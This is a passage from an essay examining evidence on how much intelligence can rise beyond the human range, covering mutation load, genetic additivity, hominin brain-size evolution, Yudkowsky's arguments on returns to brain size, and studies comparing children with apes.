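*Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (2026) points to a broader pattern in the Biobank data. Broken copies of some genes are very rare, which indicates that selection removes them quickly. The more strongly selection acts against broken copies of a gene, the lower the fluid intelligence (skill at solving unfamiliar problems) of people who carry one. Mutation-selection balance would produce this pattern if damage to important genes tends to impair the brain. Harmful mutations therefore lower intelligence, but these studies do not show that they cause most of the ordinary differences between people.

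The post's author suspects that such mutations make signals between neurons noisier. Noise would do little harm to a task the brain handles in one quick pass, like recognising an object, but it would interfere with a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Noise would also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, since a brain with noisy signals has to collect them for longer before it can respond reliably. If so, two people could have brains of the same size but make errors at very different rates.

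On this view, a person with no harmful mutations would be considerably more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, but any further increase in intelligence would require a larger brain or a better design.

### Why a genius may be no easier to design

Mutation load also affects an argument about how quickly AI will pass through the human range. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015), an article for the research project AI Impacts, suggests that the smartest people may have better-made brains of the same design as everyone else's. It therefore rejects the argument that, because the brains of the least and most intelligent people are almost identical, a designer who could build a mind like the least intelligent person's would need only a small change to build one like the most intelligent person's.

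Grace compares people's brains to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some can go a few hundred miles per hour, and others barely move because a part such as the fuel tank is broken. The resemblance between fast and slow cars should not encourage someone who is building a car from scratch and has not yet reached two miles per hour. A mechanic might fix a broken rocket car in an afternoon because almost all the design work is already done, but inventing a rocket car could take two centuries. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. Machines passed the level of a dead human long ago, but that did not mean they were about to pass the level of a living one.

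If harmful mutations cause most of the variation in intelligence, the width of the human range depends mainly on how often mutations arise and how strongly selection removes them (mutation-selection balance). The range would be just as wide whether improving the brain's design was easy or nearly impossible, so we couldn't use its width to judge how hard improvement is. Grace allows one exception, which is if the harm from a typical mutation was about as large as the gain from a typical step in design.

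The argument depends on how much of the variation comes from damage, which the genetic studies have not settled. It removes one reason to expect AI to pass through the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that AI will do so slowly.

A reader objected that computers might soon become better examples of an existing design. Grace replied that the most advanced AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and that it would be strange if researchers had a good design but only broken examples of it. Some later results are closer to the reader's view. Sinha and colleagues report that the language model DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps of their task when it had to answer immediately, while R1, a version of the same model that reasons before it answers, could carry out more than 100. Turning V3 into R1 took further training as well as a different way of answering, so it was more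 than a repair. But a machine can evidently have considerable unused ability, which its developers can sometimes bring out without making it larger.

### Connections, settings and interests

Differences in wiring could have large effects even in undamaged brains. A better design might have a larger exponent a in the scaling law. If a rose from 0.34 to 0.36 in a network of 70 billion parameters, with A unchanged, the size-dependent loss would fall by about 39 percent, slightly more than if the network were four times as large. Modest differences in how neurons connect could therefore outweigh any natural difference in brain volume.

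The post's author at first doubted that large differences in brain structure were the explanation, because they should show up in brain scans and would tend to divide people into distinct types, whereas test scores form a smooth curve. One reader proposed that brains may instead vary gradually in something like the settings engineers choose before training a neural network, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each error. For example, a connection between two neurons strengthens or weakens depending on the delay, in milliseconds, between their signals, and the exact relation probably depends on many genes. Another reader compared the human population to a set of training runs in which every setting varies slightly and some of the computers make arithmetic errors. The effect of brain size would then be hard to see in any one comparison, but might be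 clear in averages over whole species.

The author accepted that differences in settings explain a smooth curve better than differences in overall structure, but noted that large artificial networks usually tolerate small changes to their settings. Brains may be more sensitive to such changes, because a child who learns slightly faster may also seek out more to learn. Other biological differences seem less promising as explanations. One reader suggested that neurons that recover 10 percent faster after firing might help about as much as having 10 percent more neurons, but by the scaling law, 10 percent more parameters would cut the size-dependent loss by only about 3 percent.

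If settings matter most, even the best humans probably fall short of the ideal, since one person is very unlikely to have all the settings right. But each setting has a best value, so tuning would eventually stop helping. A better pattern of connections could have more lasting benefits. If it raised the exponent, its advantage would increase as the network grew.

Interests are another possible cause. A reader of the post described an eight-year-old son who interrupted a dinner conversation about paint colours to announce something he had worked out about exponentiation. A child who thinks about mathematics in every spare moment gets much more practice at it than one who thinks mostly about people. In the scaling law, this is a difference in D, the amount of training data. One person can easily spend a hundred times as long on mathematics as another, a far larger ratio than any difference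 in brain size. With b between 0.28 and 0.37, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the data-dependent loss by roughly 72 to 82 percent.

Interests can explain much of expert skill and may help explain savants. They explain *g* less convincingly, as the author replied, because time spent on mathematics is not spent on reading, yet people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Interests also set no clear limit on ability, since a machine, unlike a human expert with a limited lifespan, could study every subject for as long as there was useful material to learn from.

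### Adding up favourable genes

The physicist Stephen Hsu has tried to calculate how far intelligence could exceed that of the smartest humans. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) starts from evidence that thousands of genetic variants each have a slight influence on intelligence. If there are N variants and their effects simply add up, the number of favourable variants people carry will vary by chance with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of N, or about 100 for 10,000 variants. Von Neumann, whom Hsu places about six standard deviations above average, would have had some 600 more favourable variants than an average person. Someone with all 10,000 would be around 100 standard deviations above average. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, an article for the magazine Nautilus, Hsu translates this into an IQ of more than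 1,000, though he doubts that the scale has any meaning at that level.

The figure of 100 is probably too high even on Hsu's own assumptions, because it doesn't account for how common each variant is. Elsewhere in the paper he supposes that the unfavourable version of each variant has a frequency of 10 percent. An average person then has 1,000 unfavourable variants, and about 33 of them correspond to one standard deviation, so removing all 1,000 would raise intelligence by about 30 standard deviations. The number of variants is also uncertain, because Hsu estimated it by checking whether people with very different scores also differ at more places in the genome, and the signal he found was smaller than the noise.

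Thirty standard deviations would still be far beyond any human, so it matters whether the effects of genetic variants add up. Hsu has good evidence that they do within the normal range. Relatives resemble each other in intelligence roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and animal breeders can predict traits such as milk yield by adding up the effects of individual variants. Interactions between two rare variants matter little, because few people have both. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay on gene editing, also treats most variants as additive, with personality traits as a possible exception.

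But the normal range covers only a small part of the distance. In Hsu's example, even someone six standard deviations above average would have about 800 unfavourable variants, and the calculation extends the trend from there down to zero. A slight curve in the relation, too small to notice among living people, could greatly change the result. If x standard deviations' worth of favourable variants raised intelligence by x − 0.02x² standard deviations, three would raise it by 2.8, which would be hard to distinguish from 3, but 33 would raise it by only about 11. If the coefficient were 0.03, three would still raise it by 2.7, but 33 would raise it by almost nothing, because the harm from combining so many would cancel the benefit. The largest gain would then be about 8, from about 17 standard deviations' worth of variants, which is still more than Hsu's estimate for von Neumann.

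There are biological reasons to expect such a curve. A variant that makes neurons slightly more active might help most people who have it, but many such variants together might cause seizures. Some variants may also have no effect themselves and just tend to occur alongside others that do, in which case changing them would achieve nothing.

Hsu's best reply comes from breeding. Over more than 100 generations, researchers have bred one strain of maize for high oil content and another for low, and the two now differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation, with no sign that progress is slowing. Farmers have bred chickens to lay almost one egg a day, up from about one a month. These cases show that selection can take a trait far outside its original range. But the maize strains were bred in opposite directions, so neither has necessarily moved 32 standard deviations from the starting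 point. Breeders also worked in small steps, and any plant or bird that could not survive or reproduce dropped out along the way. Someone who edited thousands of genetic variants at once would not have this check. *How to Make Superbabies* claims that 300 edits, chosen with data from a million people, could produce someone with a greater predisposition to genius than anyone in history, but it also advises caution about going beyond naturally occurring genomes, because there is little evidence about the side effects.

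## Brain growth in human evolution

Brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in size over the past few million years, so fossils cover a much wider range of brain sizes than living people do. Yudkowsky concludes from this history that the benefits of larger brains kept outweighing their drawbacks as brains grew, and that improving the brain did not become much harder.

### What the skulls show

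Brains rarely fossilise, but a skull preserves the space the brain filled. Researchers measure this endocranial volume by casting the inside of the braincase and measuring how much water the cast displaces, or by calculating it from a CT scan. They often have to reconstruct missing parts first, and the two methods can give different volumes. A skull from Ngawi in Java measured 870 millilitres by water displacement and 959 by CT scan.

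The volumes and dates in the table come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). All the species except the chimpanzee are hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.

| Species | Approximate dates | Mean volume (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Living | 405 | | |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
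| *Homo ergaster* (or early African *H. erectus*) | 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | Before 10,000 years ago | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
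| *Homo sapiens*, today | Living | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | Over 500 |

The average human brain today is 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the late Ice Age average was 3.7 times, so Yudkowsky's figure of around four is a little high. Compared with *Australopithecus afarensis*, the ratios are 3.0 and 3.4. The ratio reaches four only when people of the late Ice Age are compared with the earliest known hominins, which had brains of about 350 millilitres some seven million years ago.

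The difference hardly matters for his main argument, which uses the figure to reject the idea that human intelligence needed a hundred times more hardware. He also thinks the record counts against models in which each equal step in ability requires multiplying the hardware. The record is too weak to support this, because an increase of 3.3 times is less than two doublings, and without a unit of ability nobody can say whether the gain from ape to human was more than two steps.

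It is also unclear how much of the gain in intelligence came from size. Yudkowsky attributes most of it to better algorithms. He argues that if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. The fossil record therefore doesn't isolate the effect of brain size.

### Neurons, elephants and whales

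Brain volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons when comparing very different species. In rodents, neurons get larger as the brain does, so a brain with twice the mass has only about 60 percent more neurons. In primates, most neurons stay small, and doubling the mass roughly doubles the number. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* credits this finding to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, whereas a rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms.

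*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion. That makes the human total about 3.1 times the chimpanzee's, close to the ratio of their brain volumes. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the mass and proportions expected of a primate with that many neurons. By these measures it is a scaled-up ordinary primate brain, although neuron counts don't measure how the neurons connect.

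Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, so volume alone does not explain human intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Only about 5.6 billion were in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer involved in planning and reasoning. The human cortex has about 16 billion, although *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages range from 10 to 21 billion.

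Some whales have brains of 5 to 10 kilograms. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* attributes the large brains of elephants and whales to their large bodies, since brain weight rises with body weight in mammals. A bigger animal has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control.

Humans have more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but this is weak evidence that cortical neurons are what matters, because researchers who already believe that humans are the most intelligent animals can try one measure after another until humans come first. Species also have different abilities, and *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* warns against calling any of them uniformly "more intelligent". Elephants and whales show that a large brain is not sufficient for human abilities when the brain's design and the body are different, but not what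 would happen if a human brain grew and kept its design.

### The argument from energy

The brain makes up about 2 percent of a person's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. Yudkowsky asks why such high energy use would survive natural selection, and reasons roughly as follows.

1. The body can spend a unit of energy on the brain, the immune system or any other organ. If the last unit spent on the immune system did more for reproduction than the last unit spent on the brain, selection would favour individuals who spent more on immunity.
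2. As spending shifts, the return on immunity falls and the return on the brain rises. The shift stops when the last unit brings about the same benefit in either place.
3. Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work for 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. The animal can keep the saving and have a smaller brain, or spend it on more thinking.
4. If more thinking brought little benefit, the brain would shrink. An animal that already outwits every deer gains nothing by outwitting them more thoroughly. The brain would also shrink if extra neurons added little to thinking.
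5. Hominid brains grew instead. So during that growth, more thinking must still have helped reproduction, and more brain tissue must still have helped thinking.

Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may install so many more that they spend more on lighting than before. But if their rooms were already bright enough, they would spend less.

A simple model shows how much the argument rules out. In the model, a brain's capacity, C, is its size multiplied by its efficiency, and each unit of size reduces reproductive success by the same amount. Brain size then evolves to the point where one more unit would reduce reproductive success as much as the added capacity would raise it. The table gives the change in size for three possible relations between capacity and reproductive success. In all three, each further unit of capacity helps less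 than the one before.

| Reproductive benefit | Size if efficiency doubles | Size if the cost of brain tissue halves |
|---|---|---|
| √C (tails off slowly) | 2 times | 4 times |
| log C (tails off faster) | Unchanged | 2 times |
| −1/C (approaches a ceiling) | 0.71 times | 1.41 times |

If better design made brains grow, the benefit of added size must have diminished more slowly than it would under a logarithm. This still allows diminishing returns, as with a square root. The benefit in the model also combines the effect of size on thinking with the effect of thinking on reproduction, and brain growth alone does not show how large each effect is. Yudkowsky accepts that his argument gives almost no numerical information about what a larger brain with the same algorithms would achieve.

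A larger difficulty is that brains grow in every row of the right-hand column, where energy becomes easier to obtain, even if the benefit is close to its ceiling. Herculano-Houzel thinks this is what happened. Great apes use about 9 percent of their energy on brains of 20 to 40 billion neurons and may have to forage for eight hours a day to support them. Cooking releases far more energy from the same food. Scientific American dates the first cooking to around 1.5 million years ago and links it to a rise from perhaps 40 billion neurons in *Homo habilis* to 60 billion in *Homo erectus* and 86 billion today. The figures for extinct species are estimates because fossils don't preserve neurons.

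In *Whence Better Brains?*, Robin Hanson similarly suggests that densely packed neurons and richer sources of energy allowed brains to grow, and that their organisation changed only slightly. If he is right, the growth is weaker evidence about the returns to intelligence, because a moderately useful brain could have expanded once its energy needs became easier to meet.

But the dates don't fit the cooking explanation very well. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) finds that brains grew between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago and then barely changed for 800,000 years. If cooking began 1.5 million years ago, it began just as the growth stopped.

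### Reproductive success and problem solving

Larger brains may have increased the number of descendants on balance, but a machine designer would want to know whether they also solved harder problems. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann had only one child, so great ability need not bring great reproductive success. Conversely, if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest may have many more children. That slight gain in ability would be no more useful than any other gain of its size to a machine working on a scientific problem.

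*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) raises the possibility that selection did not directly favour large brains. Its model follows how females divide their energy between growing the brain, the reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain learns skills that help to obtain more energy. With different settings for the challenges that individuals face and how quickly the benefits of learning tail off, the model reproduces the approximate adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, selection acts directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility. Larger brains evolve because genetic changes that increase the number of follicles late in development also enlarge the brain.

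This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it sounds. The model excludes direct selection on brain size by assuming that survival does not depend on the brain and that fertility depends only on follicles. Human-sized brains also evolve in the model only when the environment is demanding and the returns to learning diminish weakly. That agrees with his conclusion that thinking was still beneficial, although the returns may diminish weakly because of knowledge the group has accumulated. An earlier study concluded that selection for brain size must have driven the increase, but it assumed that selection on other traits did not matter.

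The assumption that the body spends each unit of energy where it helps most is more vulnerable. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that development restricts which combinations of traits can occur. In their theory, evolution stops at the best combination that development can produce, though another division of energy might be better. The last unit spent on the brain could then help much more or much less than the last unit spent on immunity, so the brain's size would be a poor guide to its return.

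### The argument from time

Yudkowsky also points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took less time than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each advance in brain design had been ten times harder than the last, he argues, evolution should have slowed drastically.

One could object that these species are arbitrary markers, and that the later step may have been a smaller improvement. Yudkowsky replies that throat shapes, tools, campfires and a graph of brain size over time all seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

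Brain growth accelerated much more in absolute terms than in percentage terms. Brains grew by about 200 millilitres per million years between *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo ergaster*, and by about 430 between *Homo ergaster* and the people of the late Ice Age. But they grew by a little over 80 percent in each interval, and the later interval was only slightly shorter. If ability depends on the ratio of brain sizes, as the errors of artificial networks depend on the ratio of network sizes, then ability accelerated much less than brain volume did.

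Researchers also disagree about how smooth the growth was. Gingerich combined 233 fossils from 14 earlier studies and found that brains stayed about the same size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, paused until 700,000 and then grew again until 10,000 years ago. Tattersall and colleagues also see irregular growth, with most increases coming when a new species appeared. In contrast, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues used 285 skulls in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024) and found that brains grew gradually relative to body size within each species. This growth was faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals.

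The choice of time scale may explain part of the disagreement. Gingerich found his four phases by grouping the fossils into 100,000-year intervals. The phases of growth look like random change with 50,000-year intervals, and the pauses look like random change with 200,000-year intervals. None of these analyses shows the long slowdown that steeply rising difficulty would produce.

The time evolution took to enlarge the hominin brain doesn't show how difficult the change was. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations, up or down, from one generation to the next. The whole increase over 3.2 million years was about 13 standard deviations. If every change had been upward, it would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. Evidently, selection did not steadily favor larger brains most of the time. The slow average pace may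 reflect how rarely the benefits of larger brains outweighed their drawbacks, rather than how hard they were to produce.

Fossils are an even worse guide to ability than to brain size. A cast of the inside of the skull shows the brain's volume and rough outline, but not its wiring or neuron density. Tools are more direct evidence of what hominins could do, but better tools did not always come with larger brains. Tattersall and colleagues note that no immediate brain growth followed the first stone tools, made more than 2.6 million years ago. The link is clearer in *Homo heidelbergensis*, whose larger brain coincides roughly with throwing spears and built shelters. But *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes sophisticated tools made by *Homo floresiensis*, which had a brain of about 430 millilitres and lived on an Indonesian island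 until about 50,000 years ago.

### Whether selection intensified

Perhaps the later improvements were much harder to make but came quickly because selection was stronger. Competition between humans depends more on brains than competition between scorpions does, so selection on intelligence probably grew stronger as hominids did more with their brains. If there was a thousand times as much of this selection after *Homo erectus*, the returns to it might have been falling steeply, even though the interval before *Homo sapiens* was short.

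Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably intensified, and thinks this could explain the apparent acceleration in brain size. But he argues that it could not hide steeply falling returns, partly because strong selection cannot skip steps. If mutation B helps only individuals who already have mutation A, A has to become common before selection can favour B. This would explain why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than a new organ.

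His other reason comes from the mathematics of mutations. If a new mutation raises the number of surviving offspring by a small fraction s, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, and in a population of N individuals it takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. At 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to 8,750 generations, or more than 200,000 years. If improvements to the brain had come to bring only minute advantages, evolution would almost have stopped.

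This sets a minimum for how much each mutation must improve reproduction, but not for how much it must improve thinking. A slight improvement in ability could bring a large advantage in any contest where the better competitor takes most of the reward, such as competition to be chosen as a mate. Yudkowsky concedes this for sexual selection, but thinks only a "baroque interpretation" of the evidence could make it an argument for diminishing returns overall.

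Yudkowsky also thinks engineers should find the same improvements easier than evolution did, because they can plan several steps ahead. Animals almost never evolve freely rotating wheels, since half a wheel is useless, but an engineer can design a whole one. *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* also share most of their brain structures, and evolution took far less time to get from the first to the second than to produce the first. He would therefore be astonished if people took eighty years to build a machine with the mind of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. This argument applies mainly to machines that work like brains. Yudkowsky observes that a chess program can beat people without resembling a human player, and a machine that matched *Homo erectus* without working like a brain might still be far from matching *Homo sapiens*.

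### One lineage and its observers

Yudkowsky argues that if returns to selection had been falling, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous and none is far more poisonous than the rest, whereas only humans build spacecraft.

Until about 40,000 years ago, humans had a close competitor in Neanderthals, who made tools and had brains as large as those of *Homo sapiens*. The gap between humans and the next most intelligent animal is so wide today partly because every species in between has died out. According to Tattersall and colleagues, brains grew separately in at least three lineages, those leading to the later *Homo erectus* of Asia, to Neanderthals and to modern humans. Brain growth was therefore not a unique accident, although the lineages are not fully independent cases because they inherited much the same brain and body from a common ancestor.

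No ape lineage outside this group evolved nearly as large a brain. That could mean returns rise once a brain passes some threshold that only hominins reached. It could also mean the benefits of a larger brain seldom outweighed the drawbacks for an ape, however much it improved the ape's thinking. It is hard to choose between these explanations from a single case.

A further problem is that people can only observe a planet where intelligence evolved. Even if apes almost never gave rise to anything like humans, everyone who studied the question would belong to one of the exceptions. Yudkowsky answers with a result from Hanson, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom later examined. If many people each have five hours to pick five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred, the few who open all five will have spent about as long on a hundred-hour lock as on a ten-hour one.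 Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be spread across the history of life, however improbable each one was.

With five such steps in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than five million years would be below 1 percent. The change from *Australopithecus* to humans was therefore probably not one of them. The calculation covers only steps that would normally take far longer than the time available, so it does not rule out a step that one ape lineage in twenty might take within a few million years. The descendants of that lineage would still find a smooth rise in brain size among their ancestors.

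### Limits on larger brains

Brains may have stopped growing because larger ones have drawbacks that have little to do with the value of thinking. Besides energy use and difficult births, *Collective action and the collaborative brain* lists some mental illnesses and a longer childhood in which parents must provide care.

Brain size also limits thinking itself, because signals take longer to cross a larger brain. The fibres that carry them can speed up only by getting thicker. Scientific American reports that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but raises its speed by only about 40 percent. A brain of eight times the volume is twice as wide, so its signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time. The fibres would need to be about four times as thick and would use about four times as much energy, even before counting their extra length. Real brains are a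 compromise, with some added delay and fewer long connections.

Making neurons smaller would save space, but it would also make them unreliable. A neuron fires when protein channels in its membrane open, and heat makes single channels open at random. When there are many channels, these random openings average out. The thinnest fibres in the brain have so few channels that they probably send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

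These limits suggest that adding neurons would bring diminishing returns, and the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian considers this very likely. But they do not set a maximum for intelligence in general. Computer chips also have to trade energy against noise, but engineers can change the materials and layout, whereas evolution can only modify existing neurons. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals all use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which may mean that the design has little room left for improvement. But evolution can miss good designs, such as the wheel, which it almost never produces, so these circuits may equally be only the best that evolution can build from neurons.

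### Neanderthals and the shrinking brain

Neanderthals had brains about 6 percent larger on average than those of people today. Yudkowsky infers from this that recent evolution has not selected strongly for larger brains as such, and that head size had not yet reached its limit. A species can die out for many reasons, including disease and small numbers, so the Neanderthals' extinction does not show that their intelligence was useless. Their skull volume also cannot show whether they were more or less intelligent than the people who replaced them.

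Human brains may even have shrunk since the Ice Age, although researchers dispute this. Tattersall and colleagues give averages of 1,499 millilitres for the late Ice Age and 1,330 today, a fall of about 11 percent. (They report 12.7 percent, which is the difference as a share of today's average.) Gingerich finds only a slight reduction. *Shrunken Social Brains?* places the decline in the Neolithic, when people took up farming, and describes it as greater than their shrinking bodies would explain.

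The comparison has weaknesses. Its Ice Age sample consists of 29 skulls that survived by chance, and the smallest volume in its modern sample is supposedly 1,250 millilitres. If modern volumes average 1,330 millilitres with a standard deviation of 10 percent, about a quarter of people should fall below 1,250, so the modern figures probably do not describe a representative set of individuals.

Tattersall and colleagues believe that the decline was real and that language caused it. They suggest that once people thought in symbols, a smaller brain could do better work with less energy. The timing is a problem for this explanation, because they date symbolic thought to about 100,000 years ago, and the large skulls in their sample come from tens of thousands of years later. But if they are right, this is the case Yudkowsky describes in his argument from energy, in which a more efficient brain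 shrinks because further thinking would add little to reproduction. He considers it plausible that this happened in recent times. He adds that people need not have become less intelligent, but that either the reproductive return to thinking or the cognitive return to brain size must have levelled off.

One reader of Yudkowsky's paper called this argument circular, since nobody has measured the reproductive success of prehistoric people except by assuming that it depends on brain size. The argument is not strictly circular, because the idea that selection moves energy to where it helps most comes from evolutionary theory and not from skulls. But the objection is partly right, because Yudkowsky infers that returns were high when brains grew and had fallen when brains shrank, so no series of skulls could prove his assumption wrong. Testing it would take separate evidence, such as whether individuals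 with larger brains had more surviving children than others in the same population.

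## Whether the human advance was a one-time gain

A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. If a modest change to an ape's brain brought such a large gain, another modest change might bring another. But the human advance may have been the kind of gain that comes only once. A village's first road to the coast, for example, may double its income, while a second road beside it will add much less. Yudkowsky sets out this objection and then tries to answer it.

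### The argument in full

Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better, so the Moon landing doesn't measure what one human brain can do. Yudkowsky compares dividing the credit for human success to working out how well each part of an investment did. Suppose someone put half her money in stocks and half in bonds, and earned 20 percent overall. If the stocks earned 30 percent, the bonds earned 10, and if the stocks earned 40, the bonds earned nothing. Similarly, the more of human success we credit to large populations and writing, the less we can credit to better brains.

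1. Humans achieve more than chimpanzees mainly because a great many people share knowledge and add to it over generations.
2. A single human is also cleverer than a single chimpanzee, but mainly because people can grasp abstractions that chimpanzees cannot represent at all, such as the number 37 or the rules of algebra.
3. Sharing knowledge and grasping abstractions are thresholds. Humans have crossed both, and there are no more like them.
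4. Larger brains and better algorithms as such therefore explain little of the human advantage.
5. So there is no reason to expect that a larger or better designed AI would surpass humans as far as humans surpass chimpanzees.

The subtraction in step 4 works only if ability and shared knowledge make separate contributions to achievement that can be added together. Yudkowsky objects that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. If the two causes multiply each other, the gap between humans and chimpanzees can't be divided between them, just as a field's area can't be divided into a part due to its length and a part due to its width. Suppose humans have three times the ability of chimpanzees and a million times the shared knowledge, and that achievement is the product of the two. Shared knowledge is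 then by far the larger factor, but tripling ability again would still triple achievement. That gain is tiny compared with a gap of three million times, as the argument claims, but it can be repeated.

People in this debate often conflate the claims that the human gain was partly collective, that no further threshold exists, and that AI will improve gradually. The first does not imply the second, because most of the human advantage could come from shared knowledge even if machines have further thresholds to cross, such as copying a skill exactly from one mind to another. Nor does the second imply the third, because ordinary engineering progress is sometimes fast, so AI could improve very quickly without crossing any threshold.

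### Culture and the comparison with apes

Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge that people pass on and add to, so that a group knows more than any member could find out alone. Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for its importance in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had long lived well. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals, but nobody had taught them how to find food there or prepare it safely. Henrich concludes that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to their ability to learn from one another.

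In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) looked for the origin of this ability in young children. Young children should do better than apes at every kind of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly at tasks that involve other people if humans are specialised for culture.

The team gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 in African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. The table gives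 the share of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

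The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills later let children learn everything else their group knows. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

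The contrast between the social and physical tasks is less clear than the total scores suggest. Social learning accounts for about two thirds of the difference between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks, and the team measured it with only three trials per participant. The tie on the physical tasks depends a good deal on a single trial, using a stick to reach a reward, in which the chimpanzees succeeded 74 percent of the time and the children 23 percent. On the other three causality tasks, the children averaged 80 percent and the chimpanzees 63 percent. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

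The tests may also be poor at detecting differences in general intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely comparably to apes, despite having much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to a bird. If monkeys and ravens can match apes on these tests, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence that their general intelligence is equal. Participants could also get many of the physical tasks right by guessing, which would make any real differences look smaller.

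The social results have drawn a different criticism. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to studies that compare Western European children with captive apes, because the apes have had little experience of European ways of interacting. The 2007 study partly meets this objection, since its apes had grown up in close contact with human carers and were bolder than the children around new people and objects. But the toddlers would still have known far more about what German adults expect when they point at something.

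Age is also a problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and human children develop slowly. An adult human would easily beat a chimpanzee on the physical tasks, but part of that advantage would come from having a fully grown brain and part from what other people had taught them. Testing toddlers removes much of the effect of teaching, but it also misses any individual ability that matures later.

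Culture may even have produced better individual brains. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared two closely related species living under similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, were better at solving problems than Bornean orangutans. We would expect this if animals with more chances to learn from others evolve to be better at learning generally, including by themselves. A comparison of two species cannot rule out some other difference in their histories. But if this explanation is right, we cannot find the contribution of intelligence by subtracting the contribution of culture from the human advantage.

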